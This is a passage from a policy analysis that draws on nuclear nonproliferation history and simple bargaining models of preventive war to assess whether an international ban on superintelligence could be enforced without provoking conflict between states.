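A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that 20 countries could start a programme. Fifteen depend on the United States and stay out, five go ahead, and sanctions stop one of the five. Counting only the sanctions that Washington imposed gives a success rate of 20 per cent. Including the 15 that stayed out raises it to 80 per cent. But if ten of those 15 never wanted a bomb, sanctions or the threat of them stopped six of the ten countries that did, or 60 per cent.

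Deterred programmes leave few documents, so nobody can be sure which of these figures is most accurate. Miller's comparison between dependent and independent countries is a reasonable way to address this, though dependent countries may also have had less need for a bomb because the United States protected them. In an ISSF roundtable on his later book, Julia MacDonald called his emphasis on American sanctions convincing.

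Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, reports that countries with nuclear power are no more likely than others to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. A power programme attracts monitoring that can reveal weapons work, and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. If AI is similar, the MIRI draft is right to let members keep monitored chips, because a country whose hospitals and businesses rely on them has a reason to follow the rules. The comparison is imperfect, because a country needs extra plants to turn reactor fuel into bombs but could train a forbidden model on the chips it already has.

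This kind of deterrence also depends on the state making the threat putting the ban ahead of its other interests. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment programme, but resumed it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan because it wanted Pakistan's help. Pakistan was able to build a weapon before the end of the 1980s. Israel also depended on American support. President Kennedy pressed it hard to accept inspections of its reactor at Dimona, but President Nixon in effect accepted its undeclared bomb in 1969.

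### Three attempts to disarm Iraq

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France declined to help rebuild the reactor, and Iraq never replaced it.

It is much less clear whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. Reiter doubts it in *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, partly because the reactor was poorly equipped to make plutonium. Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* and found that the attack set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq to use a slower and more difficult method. The programme was very inefficient, but Iraq was still on the threshold of a nuclear weapon ten years later.

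The raid may have gained valuable time, since Saddam Hussein might eventually have used the reactor for weapons and the method Iraq turned to afterwards was slower. But French technicians and international inspectors had access to Osirak, while nobody outside Iraq had access to the programme that followed. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that a strike can push a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. A government whose data centre was raided might similarly carry on with a smaller, better-hidden cluster, and with more determination than before.

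Iraq's nuclear programme ended because Iraq lost a war fought for another reason, its invasion of Kuwait. An American-led coalition attacked Iraq in January 1991 and bombed its known nuclear sites, but many bombs missed, and the coalition did not know about some sites. The ceasefire required Iraq to admit UN inspectors, who over the following years found and dismantled what the bombing had left. The inspections achieved far more than the air raids, but they were thorough because Iraq had been defeated, and no enforcer can count on that condition.

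The third attempt, the invasion of 2003, caused no delay because the programme no longer existed. On 7 March, 13 days before the invasion began, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons work. American investigators concluded in 2004 that the programme had ended in 1991. About 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the war.

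Iraq was partly responsible for the mistake, since it had obstructed inspectors for years and Saddam did not want Iran to know how weak he was. But the case shows how hard it can be for a state to prove that it has no weapons programme. Other governments could see that Iraq had given up its nuclear programme and was invaded anyway.

### North Korea

In the early 1990s the IAEA found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium, and the country announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor complex at Yongbyon. William Perry, then secretary of defence, said later that American officials "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". The main obstacle was that North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, a city of about ten million people. North Korea could therefore deter an attack before it had any nuclear weapons.

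In October 1994, the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium production under inspection, and in return the United States and its allies promised to supply fuel oil and build two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons. The freeze lasted about eight years, and North Korea never finished the two much larger reactors it had been building, which could have made plutonium for dozens of bombs a year.

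North Korea complained about the new reactors, which fell years behind schedule, and in 2002 American officials accused it of secretly working on uranium enrichment. The agreement collapsed, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. UN sanctions since then have made the country poorer but have not made it give up its weapons, and Chinese trade has kept its economy going.

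A deal therefore gained more time than any of the air strikes on Iraq clearly did, and without a war, but it did not end North Korea's programme. North Korea's leaders have since cited Libya as a reason not to trust another offer. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, who was killed soon afterwards. North Korea's foreign ministry described Libya's disarmament as the first stage of an invasion.

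### Iran from Stuxnet to 2026

Iran has faced almost every kind of pressure that a ban on superintelligence might involve. The first was covert sabotage with Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel. It made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin until they broke, while showing operators normal readings. Outside analysts estimate that it destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. Iran replaced them within about a year and did not start a war over the attack, which is roughly what the model predicts for covert sabotage.

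Sanctions were far more expensive for Iran. Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute, a think tank, writes that nuclear and other sanctions cost Iran hundreds of billions of dollars in income over forty years. The sanctions helped to bring about the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran shipped out or diluted about 98 per cent of its enriched uranium. It would then have needed about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. Iran kept to the main limits until 2019, the year after President Trump reimposed sanctions.

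Miller (2019) argues that a bargain like this needs prompt and meaningful relief from sanctions, backed if necessary by government export credits. Foreign companies were slow to return to Iran even while the deal was in force, because they feared the sanctions would come back. He also suggests that Washington may have to lift penalties unrelated to nuclear weapons, so that restraint brings a visible reward.

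By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for around ten bombs if it enriched the material further. Israel attacked on 13 June, and on 22 June the United States dropped fourteen of its largest bunker-busting bombs on Iran's enrichment sites. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a classified American intelligence assessment reportedly concluded that the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. The Pentagon later claimed the delay was closer to two years.

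Much of that gap comes from doubt about what survived. Building new centrifuge halls takes years, but a government that had saved its enriched uranium and a few hundred centrifuges could enrich the uranium to weapons grade in a small hidden plant. After the strikes, Iran restricted the inspectors who might have found out what was left. An attacker that destroyed a large data centre would also struggle to estimate the delay if it did not know who held copies of the model.

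Eisenstadt expected Iran to try to rebuild after any strike, in civilian districts or deep underground, and thought further attacks might be necessary for years. The United States and Israel were attacking Iran again by 1 March 2026, less than nine months after the first strikes. Iran retaliated across the Gulf, hitting targets that included the Amazon data centres. Iran has still not tested a nuclear weapon, and it is too early to say how much time the second campaign gained. The delay from the first campaign was evidently too short, or too uncertain, for the attackers to rely on.

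The Soufan Center (2025) thinks the strikes have probably also led several other governments to reconsider their nuclear policies, including American partners such as South Korea, Japan and Saudi Arabia.

### What the statistics say about strikes

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps have studied when states attack nuclear programmes and what the attacks achieve. Their 2010 paper, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, covers every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to do either if they had fought the target before, if the target was highly authoritarian, or if the two had different foreign policy aims.

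Fox and colleagues reran the calculation in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same coefficient for past violent conflict, 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. A result like this would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The rerun confirms the arithmetic but does not check whether the list of cases is complete, and governments rarely disclose attacks they considered but decided against.

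The study also found that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not generally deter attackers. States accepted serious consequences when they thought the danger was great enough. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's expectation that governments which truly feared superintelligence would act. Such fears did influence some decisions, however. Fuhrmann reports that India called off an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly for fear of condemnation, and that George W. Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb a Syrian reactor in 2007 because a strike would cause "severe blowback".

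Israel bombed the Syrian reactor, and Syria never rebuilt it. This is the clearest success on the list. The reactor, which North Korea had helped to build, was not yet running, and Syria had no alternative site.

Syria had the features that generally made strikes more effective. Fuhrmann and Kreps studied the results of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks caused modest delays, and wartime attacks did worse because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. The attacks that worked came long before the target was close to a bomb, when international law gives an attacker the least support.

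In January 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps applied these findings to Iran in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*. They thought an attack was less likely than news coverage implied, because Iran and Israel had never fought a war directly. They also expected an attack to achieve little, because Iran had several sites, perhaps some secret ones, and enough engineers to rebuild. The attack came thirteen years later, after Iran and Israel twice exchanged direct fire in 2024. That earlier fighting fits their account of why states attack, and the need for a second campaign fits their doubts about how much an attack would achieve.

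However, they have very little evidence on peacetime attacks. By 2012 they counted only two since 1941, against Iraq and Syria, and both targets were unusually easy. The United States considered attacking China and North Korea but decided that the likely consequences were too serious. Governments tend to strike where they expect to succeed, so the average result makes strikes look more effective than they would be against a hard target. Sanctions look less effective than they are, because most of their successes go unseen while their failures are visible.

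### Allies, isolated states and great powers

The cases differ most in what the United States could take away from the target.

| Target | Cases | What the target stood to lose | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent allies | South Korea, Taiwan | American protection, loans and nuclear fuel | Both stopped, Taiwan only after a second confrontation |
| Isolated weaker states | Iraq, Syria, North Korea, Iran | Trade, facilities and sometimes the regime itself | Delays from months to decades; North Korea built a bomb |
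| Great powers | Soviet Union, China | Little that Washington could take without a major war | Both tested a bomb, with no clear delay |

A ban on superintelligence would have one advantage over past efforts to stop nuclear weapons programmes. Almost every country depends on a few suppliers for advanced chips, so many more governments are in something like South Korea's position than ever relied on American nuclear fuel. A credible threat to cut off chips and trade might stop most of them from starting a project, and this success would go unnoticed because there would be no project to detect.

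A ban would be difficult to enforce because the most advanced AI projects are in the United States and China, and outside pressure has never stopped a great power from building nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, during fighting on their border, but China already had nuclear weapons and kept them. Great powers have accepted limits on their arsenals, but only through bargains they negotiated as partners after acquiring the weapons.

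Isolated states are hard to pressure because they have already lost most of what an enforcer could threaten to take away. They have also seen what happened to Iraq and Libya. The most productive approach with them has been to strike a bargain early and keep it, though Washington has struggled to keep such bargains.

### Has the method worked before?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity has managed the spread of nuclear weapons fairly well. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them.

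Enforcement is only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. Many never wanted them, or decided that an ally's were enough. Most countries that had a strong industrial base, did not depend on America and made a determined effort to build the bomb succeeded. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most countries joined, lets five of the nine nuclear-armed states keep their weapons, so its strongest enforcers never had to give up what they denied to others. A ban on superintelligence would require them to forgo it themselves.

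Their second claim, that there has been no large-scale nuclear war, is true, but it is evidence about the use of nuclear weapons, not their development. Governments with nuclear weapons have chosen not to use them because the other side could hit back. A ban on superintelligence has to stop governments from building it at all, and the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon only about four years after Hiroshima.

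The 2025 strike on Iran, which they also cite, is a precedent that shows an American president will use force to stop a weapons programme. It is weak evidence that force works, since the same governments were bombing Iran again the following spring.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that eighty years without superintelligence "might well be enough". The nuclear record gives some reason to hope for a shorter delay. Pressure and bargains gained eight years in North Korea and several decades in South Korea and Taiwan, and researchers might use such delays to learn how to build AI safely. But a delay would help only if it held back every serious project at once, because the ban would fail as soon as one project succeeded.

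### Could a ban survive one failure?

Nine more countries, including South Africa, followed the United States in acquiring nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2006, about one every seven years. The world survived each of these acquisitions, but it would not survive the first superintelligence if the advocates of a ban are right.

That makes the required success rate extremely high. Suppose that 20 projects try to build superintelligence while a ban is in force, and that enforcers have an independent 95 per cent chance of stopping each. They would have about a 36 per cent chance of stopping all 20 (0.95²⁰). To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all, they would need about a 99.5 per cent chance of stopping each one. Similarly, a ban with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year would have about a 45 per cent chance of lasting eighty years.

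These figures are invented, and the attempts would not be independent. A well-publicised success against the first project might discourage the rest, or a discovery that made training cheap might help them all. Still, no part of the nuclear record comes near 99.5 per cent, except perhaps among the dependent allies, whose decisions left so little evidence.

However, a ban could survive many breaches that fell short of superintelligence. North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not set off a general exit. If the MIRI draft's limit is far below the dangerous level, a government could train a model at ten times that limit without creating much danger, and the others would have time to respond. This is the best argument for a low limit. The nuclear powers had no such margin, because they could be sure that a state had succeeded only when it tested a bomb.

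Each breach would use up some of the margin, perhaps permanently. North Korea's warheads stayed in the country, but nuclear technology did spread from Pakistan. A network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, which made their own attempts easier. A forbidden AI model would spread much more easily than centrifuges, and every later project could then start from a more advanced model.

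## Whether enforcement would provoke war

The United States considered bombing nuclear sites in China and North Korea but judged the likely consequences too serious. A government enforcing a ban on superintelligence would have the same worry. A deliberate attack on a rival's project could start a war, as could sabotage that the attacker meant to keep small.

### Why states fight over a future shift in power

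War destroys things that both sides want, so both should usually prefer some bargain to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why they sometimes fight anyway. One reason is that each side hides its strength and intentions, so they can disagree about who would win. Another is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side has no way to guarantee that it will honor the deal after it grows stronger. Robert Powell built on this idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showing that a large, rapid shift in power can lead to war even if both sides know everything about each other.

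Superintelligence could be an extreme case. A government about to build it might sincerely promise to leave its rivals alone, but they would have no way to hold it to the promise once it could dominate them. A rival that foresees this may attack while it still can.

### A two-period model

A simplified version of Powell's argument shows when this happens. Each year, two states, D (declining) and R (rising), divide a prize worth 1. R will be stronger next year, and the winner of a war would get the whole prize every year from then on.

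- *p*₁ is R's chance of winning a war fought now.
- *p*₂ is R's chance of winning a war fought next year.
- *c*ᴅ and *c*ʀ are what a war would cost each state, measured in years of the prize.
- δ is the weight that both states put on next year compared with this year. At 0.9, a prize of 1 every year for ever is worth 10 today.

If D waits, the most R can offer is the whole of this year's prize. From next year, R will accept nothing worse than it could get by fighting then. D therefore fights now if

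δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > (1 − δ)(*c*ᴅ + δ*c*ʀ)

The left side measures how much R's power grows, and the right side measures what the two states save by staying at peace. The table sets δ at 0.9 and *p*₁ at 0.5.

| Cost of war to each state | R's chance of winning next year (*p*₂) | Left side | Right side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.19 | Peace |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.355 | 0.19 | War |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.355 | 1.9 | Peace |

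In the middle row, war is worth 4 to each state, while a permanent even split would be worth 5. But next year R could expect 8.5 from a war, so it would no longer settle for 5. D can get at most 2.35 by waiting, so it attacks now.

The costs of 10 in the last row stand for nuclear retaliation. They equal the value of the whole prize, so D keeps the peace however strong R becomes. Retaliation is not certain, but if a conventional war costs each side 1 and a nuclear war costs 10, a chance of about 10 per cent that the war turns nuclear is enough to prevent the war in the middle row.

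The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. If R's chance of winning rose from 0.5 to 0.95 in equal steps over four years instead of one, D would not attack, because R could compensate D in the meantime. As Delaney points out, China would have little to fear if its AI always stayed nearly as good as America's.

The model probably makes attacking look more attractive than it is, because it assumes that a war settles the matter permanently, when a strike may only delay a project.

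### If both governments expect to die

So far R has gained from its new power, but it would not gain if superintelligence escaped its control and killed everyone. Suppose both governments believe this would happen with probability *q* and value the outcome at zero. If R built superintelligence and survived, it could expect 8.5 next year, compared with 5 from keeping an even split. R therefore prefers the even split once *q* exceeds about 41 per cent. D can then believe R's promise not to build, because keeping it is in R's own interest.

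*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) reaches a similar result with a more detailed model of the race. When the model includes accumulating risks such as misuse and misalignment, those risks could create conditions for cooperation. A RAND model treats the decision to speed up as a trade-off between the perceived benefit of being first and the perceived risks. Much therefore depends on what governments believe about the danger and what they think their rivals believe.

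The most dangerous combination is a frightened government facing a confident one. If D is sure that R's project will kill everyone, waiting gives it one more year of the prize and then nothing. It would accept war losses of up to 4 to stop R, about twice what it would accept to avoid domination. It would not accept the loss of 10 from a nuclear war unless it considered extinction much worse than losing the prize. If it counts extinction as a loss of 20, waiting is worth −17 and a nuclear war −5, so it attacks. Yudkowsky's TIME article also ranked extinction as worse than nuclear war.

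Warnings about superintelligence may make war less likely if both Washington and Beijing believe them, but more likely if only one does.

### Could the stronger side bind itself?

The commitment problem would disappear if R could make its promise binding. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest give two reasons why the United States would find this difficult. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that looks large today might seem trivial to a government that had since achieved enormous economic growth and military power. The second, the type shift problem, is that the people in charge, or their aims, might change after the promise is made.

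Leaders usually keep public promises because breaking them damages their reputations. But Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States benefited. Other countries normally punish bad faith in later dealings, but a country under American domination might have no chance to.

A stronger method is to give up the ability to dominate others, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explores a technical version, in which secure devices fitted to AI chips would limit what the chips' owners could do and prove those limits to others. Such devices might guarantee that AI will not upset the balance of power between major states, or only that it will not undermine their nuclear deterrents. In the model, with war costs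 of 1, a guarantee that kept *p*₂ below about 0.77 would prevent war.

To prevent an attack, Washington would only have to convince Beijing that American domination was sufficiently unlikely. Patell and Guest note that a rival may doubt that decisive superiority is possible, that the United States will achieve it, or that Washington would use it to destroy other governments. If D expects either a jump to 0.95 or no change, it attacks only when it puts the chance of the jump above about 59 per cent.

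A ban that every state obeys is the most complete guarantee of this kind, because no state gains the new power. But each government must then worry that others have secret projects, so the commitment problem becomes one of detection.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, considered whether AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks might tempt states into war. They wrote it as a working paper, and RAND also published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They identify four variables:

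- the shift in power that leaders expect
- how well each way of preventing it would work
- what each would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable

The two-period model omits the last of these. A leader who expects to fight the rival anyway, or to face intolerable demands later, loses less by fighting early.

In his newsletter *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) quotes the conditions that Burdette and Demelash consider most dangerous. Leaders would have to believe that AI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will be rapid, and that whoever gets there first will stay ahead. They would also have to believe that force could stop the rival without starting a general war. Leaders who believed all this "might roll the iron dice" and use force.

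Burdette and Demelash analysed three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A possible reason, based on the model, is that a state that already has a powerful new technology may expect to win with smaller losses. However, the United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it, which is a reason for caution about this finding.

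Under a ban, an American attack on a Chinese project would count as an attempt to prevent a monopoly only if the United States had stopped its own projects.

Not everyone finds the low estimate reassuring. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the runners-up regularly went to war directly. This is weak evidence of what governments would do, because players in a game don't face the consequences of war. Rendall and colleagues suggest the risk may be low at present because policymakers are likely to regard superintelligence as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an apparently harmless activity, but they think war would be more likely if a rival's AI systems were visibly in an intelligence explosion.

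Leaders' doubt that powerful AI could transform the world may therefore be helping to keep the peace. This is awkward for anyone campaigning for a ban, because leaders who are persuaded may be more willing to attack. Clark describes this dilemma over whether to tell policymakers what AI could do. It would help to stress the danger of losing control of AI rather than a rival's dominance, because fear of a rival also gives leaders a reason to race.

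### Attacks made on suspicion

In Powell's argument, power shifts whatever anyone does, but building superintelligence is a choice. *Known Unknowns* (2014), by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, examines shifts in power that result from a state's choice to arm. They found that if a rival can see a state arming and would attack it for doing so, the state does not arm and there is no war. Fighting starts when arming is hard to see, because a government may then hope to finish a weapon before its rivals notice, and the rivals, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro apply the theory to the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

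They also conclude that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to wage it against countries that are not arming. Suppose an enforcer gains 100 from stopping a real project and loses 60 from any attack. It then needs to be at least 60 per cent sure that the project exists before attacking. If better weapons cut the loss to 20, it will attack when it is only 20 per cent sure, and up to four in five attacks made at that level of confidence would hit a country with no such project.

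This is a serious warning about enforcing a ban, because a cheap and precise way to disable data centres would make the threat of force more credible but mistaken attacks more common. It also supports funding inspectors before bombers, since full visibility would prevent both secret projects and attacks.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a study of possible responses to a rival's lead, concludes that uncertainty about advanced AI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong. But uncertainty might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while they cannot tell how large or how close the danger is.

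### Is the race or the sabotage to blame?

Most of the published objections to enforcement by threat concern MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja answer many of them by arguing that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, since states would have the motive and means to attack one another's projects even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They think an agreed ladder of responses, talks about limits and, eventually, inspections would make an existing conflict less chaotic.

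Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a race could cause a crisis without sabotage. In their example, an American project pulls ahead of China and keeps control of self-improving AI, but does not achieve superintelligence. The balance of power barely changes, yet Beijing condemns the attempt to gain a monopoly as a severe escalation.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, say they cannot determine whether a race or a system of deterrence carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation. So Hendrycks and Khoja have a reasonable case that MAIM could be safer than an unregulated race, but they have not shown that it would be safer than a ban with working inspections. They also write that without cooperative measures, "escalation is unavoidable" between rational states, so the stability of their proposal depends heavily on cooperation that rivals have not yet agreed to.

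### Misread intelligence

Rehman and his co-authors at RAND also warn that a government might sabotage a project too early because it overestimated a rival's progress. Mazarr, one of the co-authors, doubts that intelligence about another country's AI would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Part of the difficulty, according to Rendall and colleagues, is that analysts can count planes and missiles but have only imprecise tests of what an AI system can do. Two governments could both think they were ahead, or enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already compromised their systems.

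Hendrycks and Khoja agree that such errors make conflict more likely, but say they would occur in any race. They would, but errors that lead to sabotage are harder to reverse. A government that overestimates its rival and races faster can correct its mistake later, but it cannot undo the sabotage of a rival's data centre. MAIM would therefore make good intelligence more important. Inspections could provide it, but only once governments had agreed to admit the inspectors.

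A victim may also misread an attack. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and question whether a state could tell who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this does not matter, because the risk of sabotage can deter a project whoever the saboteur is.

The deterrence argument is right, but a state whose training run fails still has to decide whom to blame. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons. During a crisis, officials might mistake an accident for an attack, or punish China for something Russia did. An agreed escalation ladder would help only if governments also had a quick way to deny responsibility and be believed.

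### Pressure to strike early, and the case for going faster

A government that expects to lose its chance to act will be tempted to act too soon. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage et al., 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, includes conflicting views on whether faster AI development would strengthen that temptation.

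Miles Brundage argues that it would. Companies and countries already cut corners to stay ahead, and the consequences grow as AI becomes more capable. A state that believed another was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel an "imperative to strike first". In the same collection, Karl Mueller adds that the belief need not be correct. Fearon may be right that AI will never make a disarming first strike possible, but leaders who fear one could still attack.

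Sarah Kreps, by contrast, thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals can do and intend to do. She argues that a faster, more open race would shorten that period and give everyone similar expectations. She also expects AGI to reduce misunderstandings because it could improve predictions.

Kreps and Powell address different causes of war. Faster development might reduce disagreement about who is ahead, but it would also make power shift over a shorter time. That makes war more likely in the two-period model, which has no uncertainty. Kreps's argument also depends on rivals being able to see each other's progress, and governments that expect a decisive advantage have a strong reason to keep their work secret.

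Kreps's warning is still relevant to a ban, which would prolong the period before superintelligence, perhaps for decades. If inspectors could not see what AI developers were doing, governments might spend those decades suspecting one another. A ban would avoid the danger she describes only if it gave governments more information about one another than the race it replaced.

Abecassis objects that AI could improve itself within days or weeks, which would leave little time for talks. Hendrycks and Khoja estimate months to years, which would leave much more. But they concede that some states might not wait. They give the example of Russia, which has a weak AI programme and might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. An agreed ladder of sabotage offers such a country little unless it can carry out the lower steps.

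### Dispersing and hardening data centres

A government that expects sabotage will try to protect its projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that this could leave a missile strike as the only remaining threat. State-backed projects will probably have much better security than today's companies, and may use many AI systems to find and fix weaknesses in their software. Better surveillance could also catch human saboteurs. If hacking and covert sabotage stopped working, a rival that mistakenly believed a particular data centre was training the most advanced AI might fire missiles at it and risk nuclear war.

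This could happen even if only some rivals lost the ability to sabotage quietly, since those rivals would have few other options. Quiet sabotage may also be less effective than MAIM assumes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, citing 2022 research by Max Smeets, that even leading states struggle to cause severe, targeted damage with cyberattacks. AI may have changed that, and they say its effect on the balance between attackers and defenders is unknown.

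Hendrycks and Khoja expect such protection to slow a project down, and they want states to avoid hardening that looks like a drastic escalation. By contrast, Burdette and Demelash, whom Clark quotes, advise investing in "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers" so that a rival has less to gain by attacking. Frelinger and Mueller also favour resilience.

Both sides have a point, because hardening a project could lead to peace in the end but be most dangerous while it is under way. Once a project is thoroughly protected, attacking it may be pointless. Until then, rivals can see their chance of a successful attack shrinking. If sabotage had an 80 per cent chance of success this year but would have only a 20 per cent chance in two years, a government that expected to need it would be under great pressure to act now.

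Katzke and Futerman note that a government would probably have to centralise its work to keep its secrets safe, making that work more vulnerable to a single military attack. Spreading the work across many sites would reduce that danger but give spies and thieves more places to target.

A rule against hardening would have to distinguish bunkers and missile defences from ordinary security. Every government should want foreign companies to protect dangerous models from criminals, but the same protection may also keep out saboteurs. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is strongest in the short term, while data centres are still easy to damage. In the long term, it relies on states leaving valuable projects exposed to attack, which few would do without evidence that their rivals were doing the same.

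### Retaliation outside AI

A victim of sabotage can retaliate by other means. China could answer an attack on a data centre by damaging American satellites or power stations, or by cutting off exports of rare earth metals, as it partly did during the 2025 trade dispute. It could also put pressure on Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into war, since the island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

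Even a limited attack could grow into something much larger:

1. An American cyberattack cuts the power to a Chinese data centre and accidentally blacks out a nearby city.
2. China disables part of the American electricity grid in return.
3. The United States puts bombers on alert to discourage further attacks.
4. China cannot tell whether the bombers are a warning or preparation for war, so it readies its nuclear missiles.
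5. One side misreads a radar signal and launches first.

If each step had a 30 per cent chance of leading to the next, a single act of sabotage would have about a 0.8 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war. But sabotage mostly delays projects, so a government might have to repeat it. Ten separate attacks would carry a combined risk of about 8 per cent.

An agreed escalation ladder could reduce this risk considerably. If it helped each side recognise a limited response, and cut the chance of escalation at each step to 20 per cent, the risk from ten attacks would fall to about 1.6 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why Hendrycks and Khoja's proposal could be valuable even if it failed to stop a race.

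However, both sides would have to understand the escalation ladder in the same way. Hendrycks and Khoja intend limited sabotage as a last warning, but a rival could easily mistake it for the beginning of an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that the important governments "have to already believe in MAIM for MAIM to work". They also recall a problem from nuclear security, that there is always someone who hasn't been told.

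AI's military uses make misunderstanding more likely. Patell and Guest report that the American government has awarded contracts worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. An attack meant to stop a company's training run might also disable software that the armed forces depend on, and a government could mistake it for the start of a war. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI is leaving leaders less time to decide in a crisis. They also think automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and point to the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent.

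Patell and Guest add that a company's independence from its government may not protect it. Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose program beat the best human players of the board game Go, to American state power. China might therefore hold the United States responsible if a private American company broke the ban, or treat an attack on a Chinese company as an attack on China.

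### The ban as a pretext

A government that wanted a war for other reasons could also accuse its enemy of building superintelligence as a pretext. On 21 February 2022, three days before invading Ukraine, President Putin claimed that Ukraine intended to build nuclear weapons. A ban on superintelligence would make such accusations easier, because nearly every developed country has data centres, while few countries have uranium enrichment plants. Under the MIRI draft, an unregistered cluster of just seventeen H100s would be a violation.

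A government that really was building superintelligence could also dismiss a truthful accusation as an excuse for aggression, and many countries would remember the false claims that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The more often powerful states misused the ban, the harder it would be to gather support against a real breach.

Rehman and his co-authors make a related complaint, calling the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and that a rival which sabotages its project is defending itself. That is a fair answer if the state really is seeking dominance, but it does not help when only the attacker claims that it is.

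The MIRI draft's limits on the use of force would rule out some abuses. But the United States or China could still veto an inspection that might clear the accused, then cite its own unpublished intelligence as a pretext for an attack.

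## Whether the United States and China could enforce a ban together

If the United States and China enforced the ban together, misread sabotage and false accusations would be less dangerous, and the two countries would have much more power over everyone else. The MIRI draft therefore begins with an agreement between them and builds the rest of the coalition around it.

### Why the main proposals need both powers

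If either the United States or China stopped, the other could keep working towards superintelligence, and both could answer an attack with nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues conclude that an agreement needs both countries and must accommodate the strategic interests of each. They expect a coalition led by the two to attract nearly every other state, mostly by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and to sanction governments that still refuse.

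The United States and China together hold most of the computing power behind frontier AI. If they cooperated, a country cut off from American chips could no longer get Chinese ones instead.

Rival superpowers have enforced a limit together before. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that it had found what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert. American intelligence confirmed it, and both governments, along with Britain, France and West Germany, pressed South Africa to abandon the test, which it did within weeks. The pressure prevented a visible test but did not end the weapons programme, and South Africa went on to build six bombs.

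Scher and colleagues limit the draft's Executive Council to the United States and China at first because a small council can update the rules quickly as the technology changes. Other states with significant power or leverage over AI development would join later.

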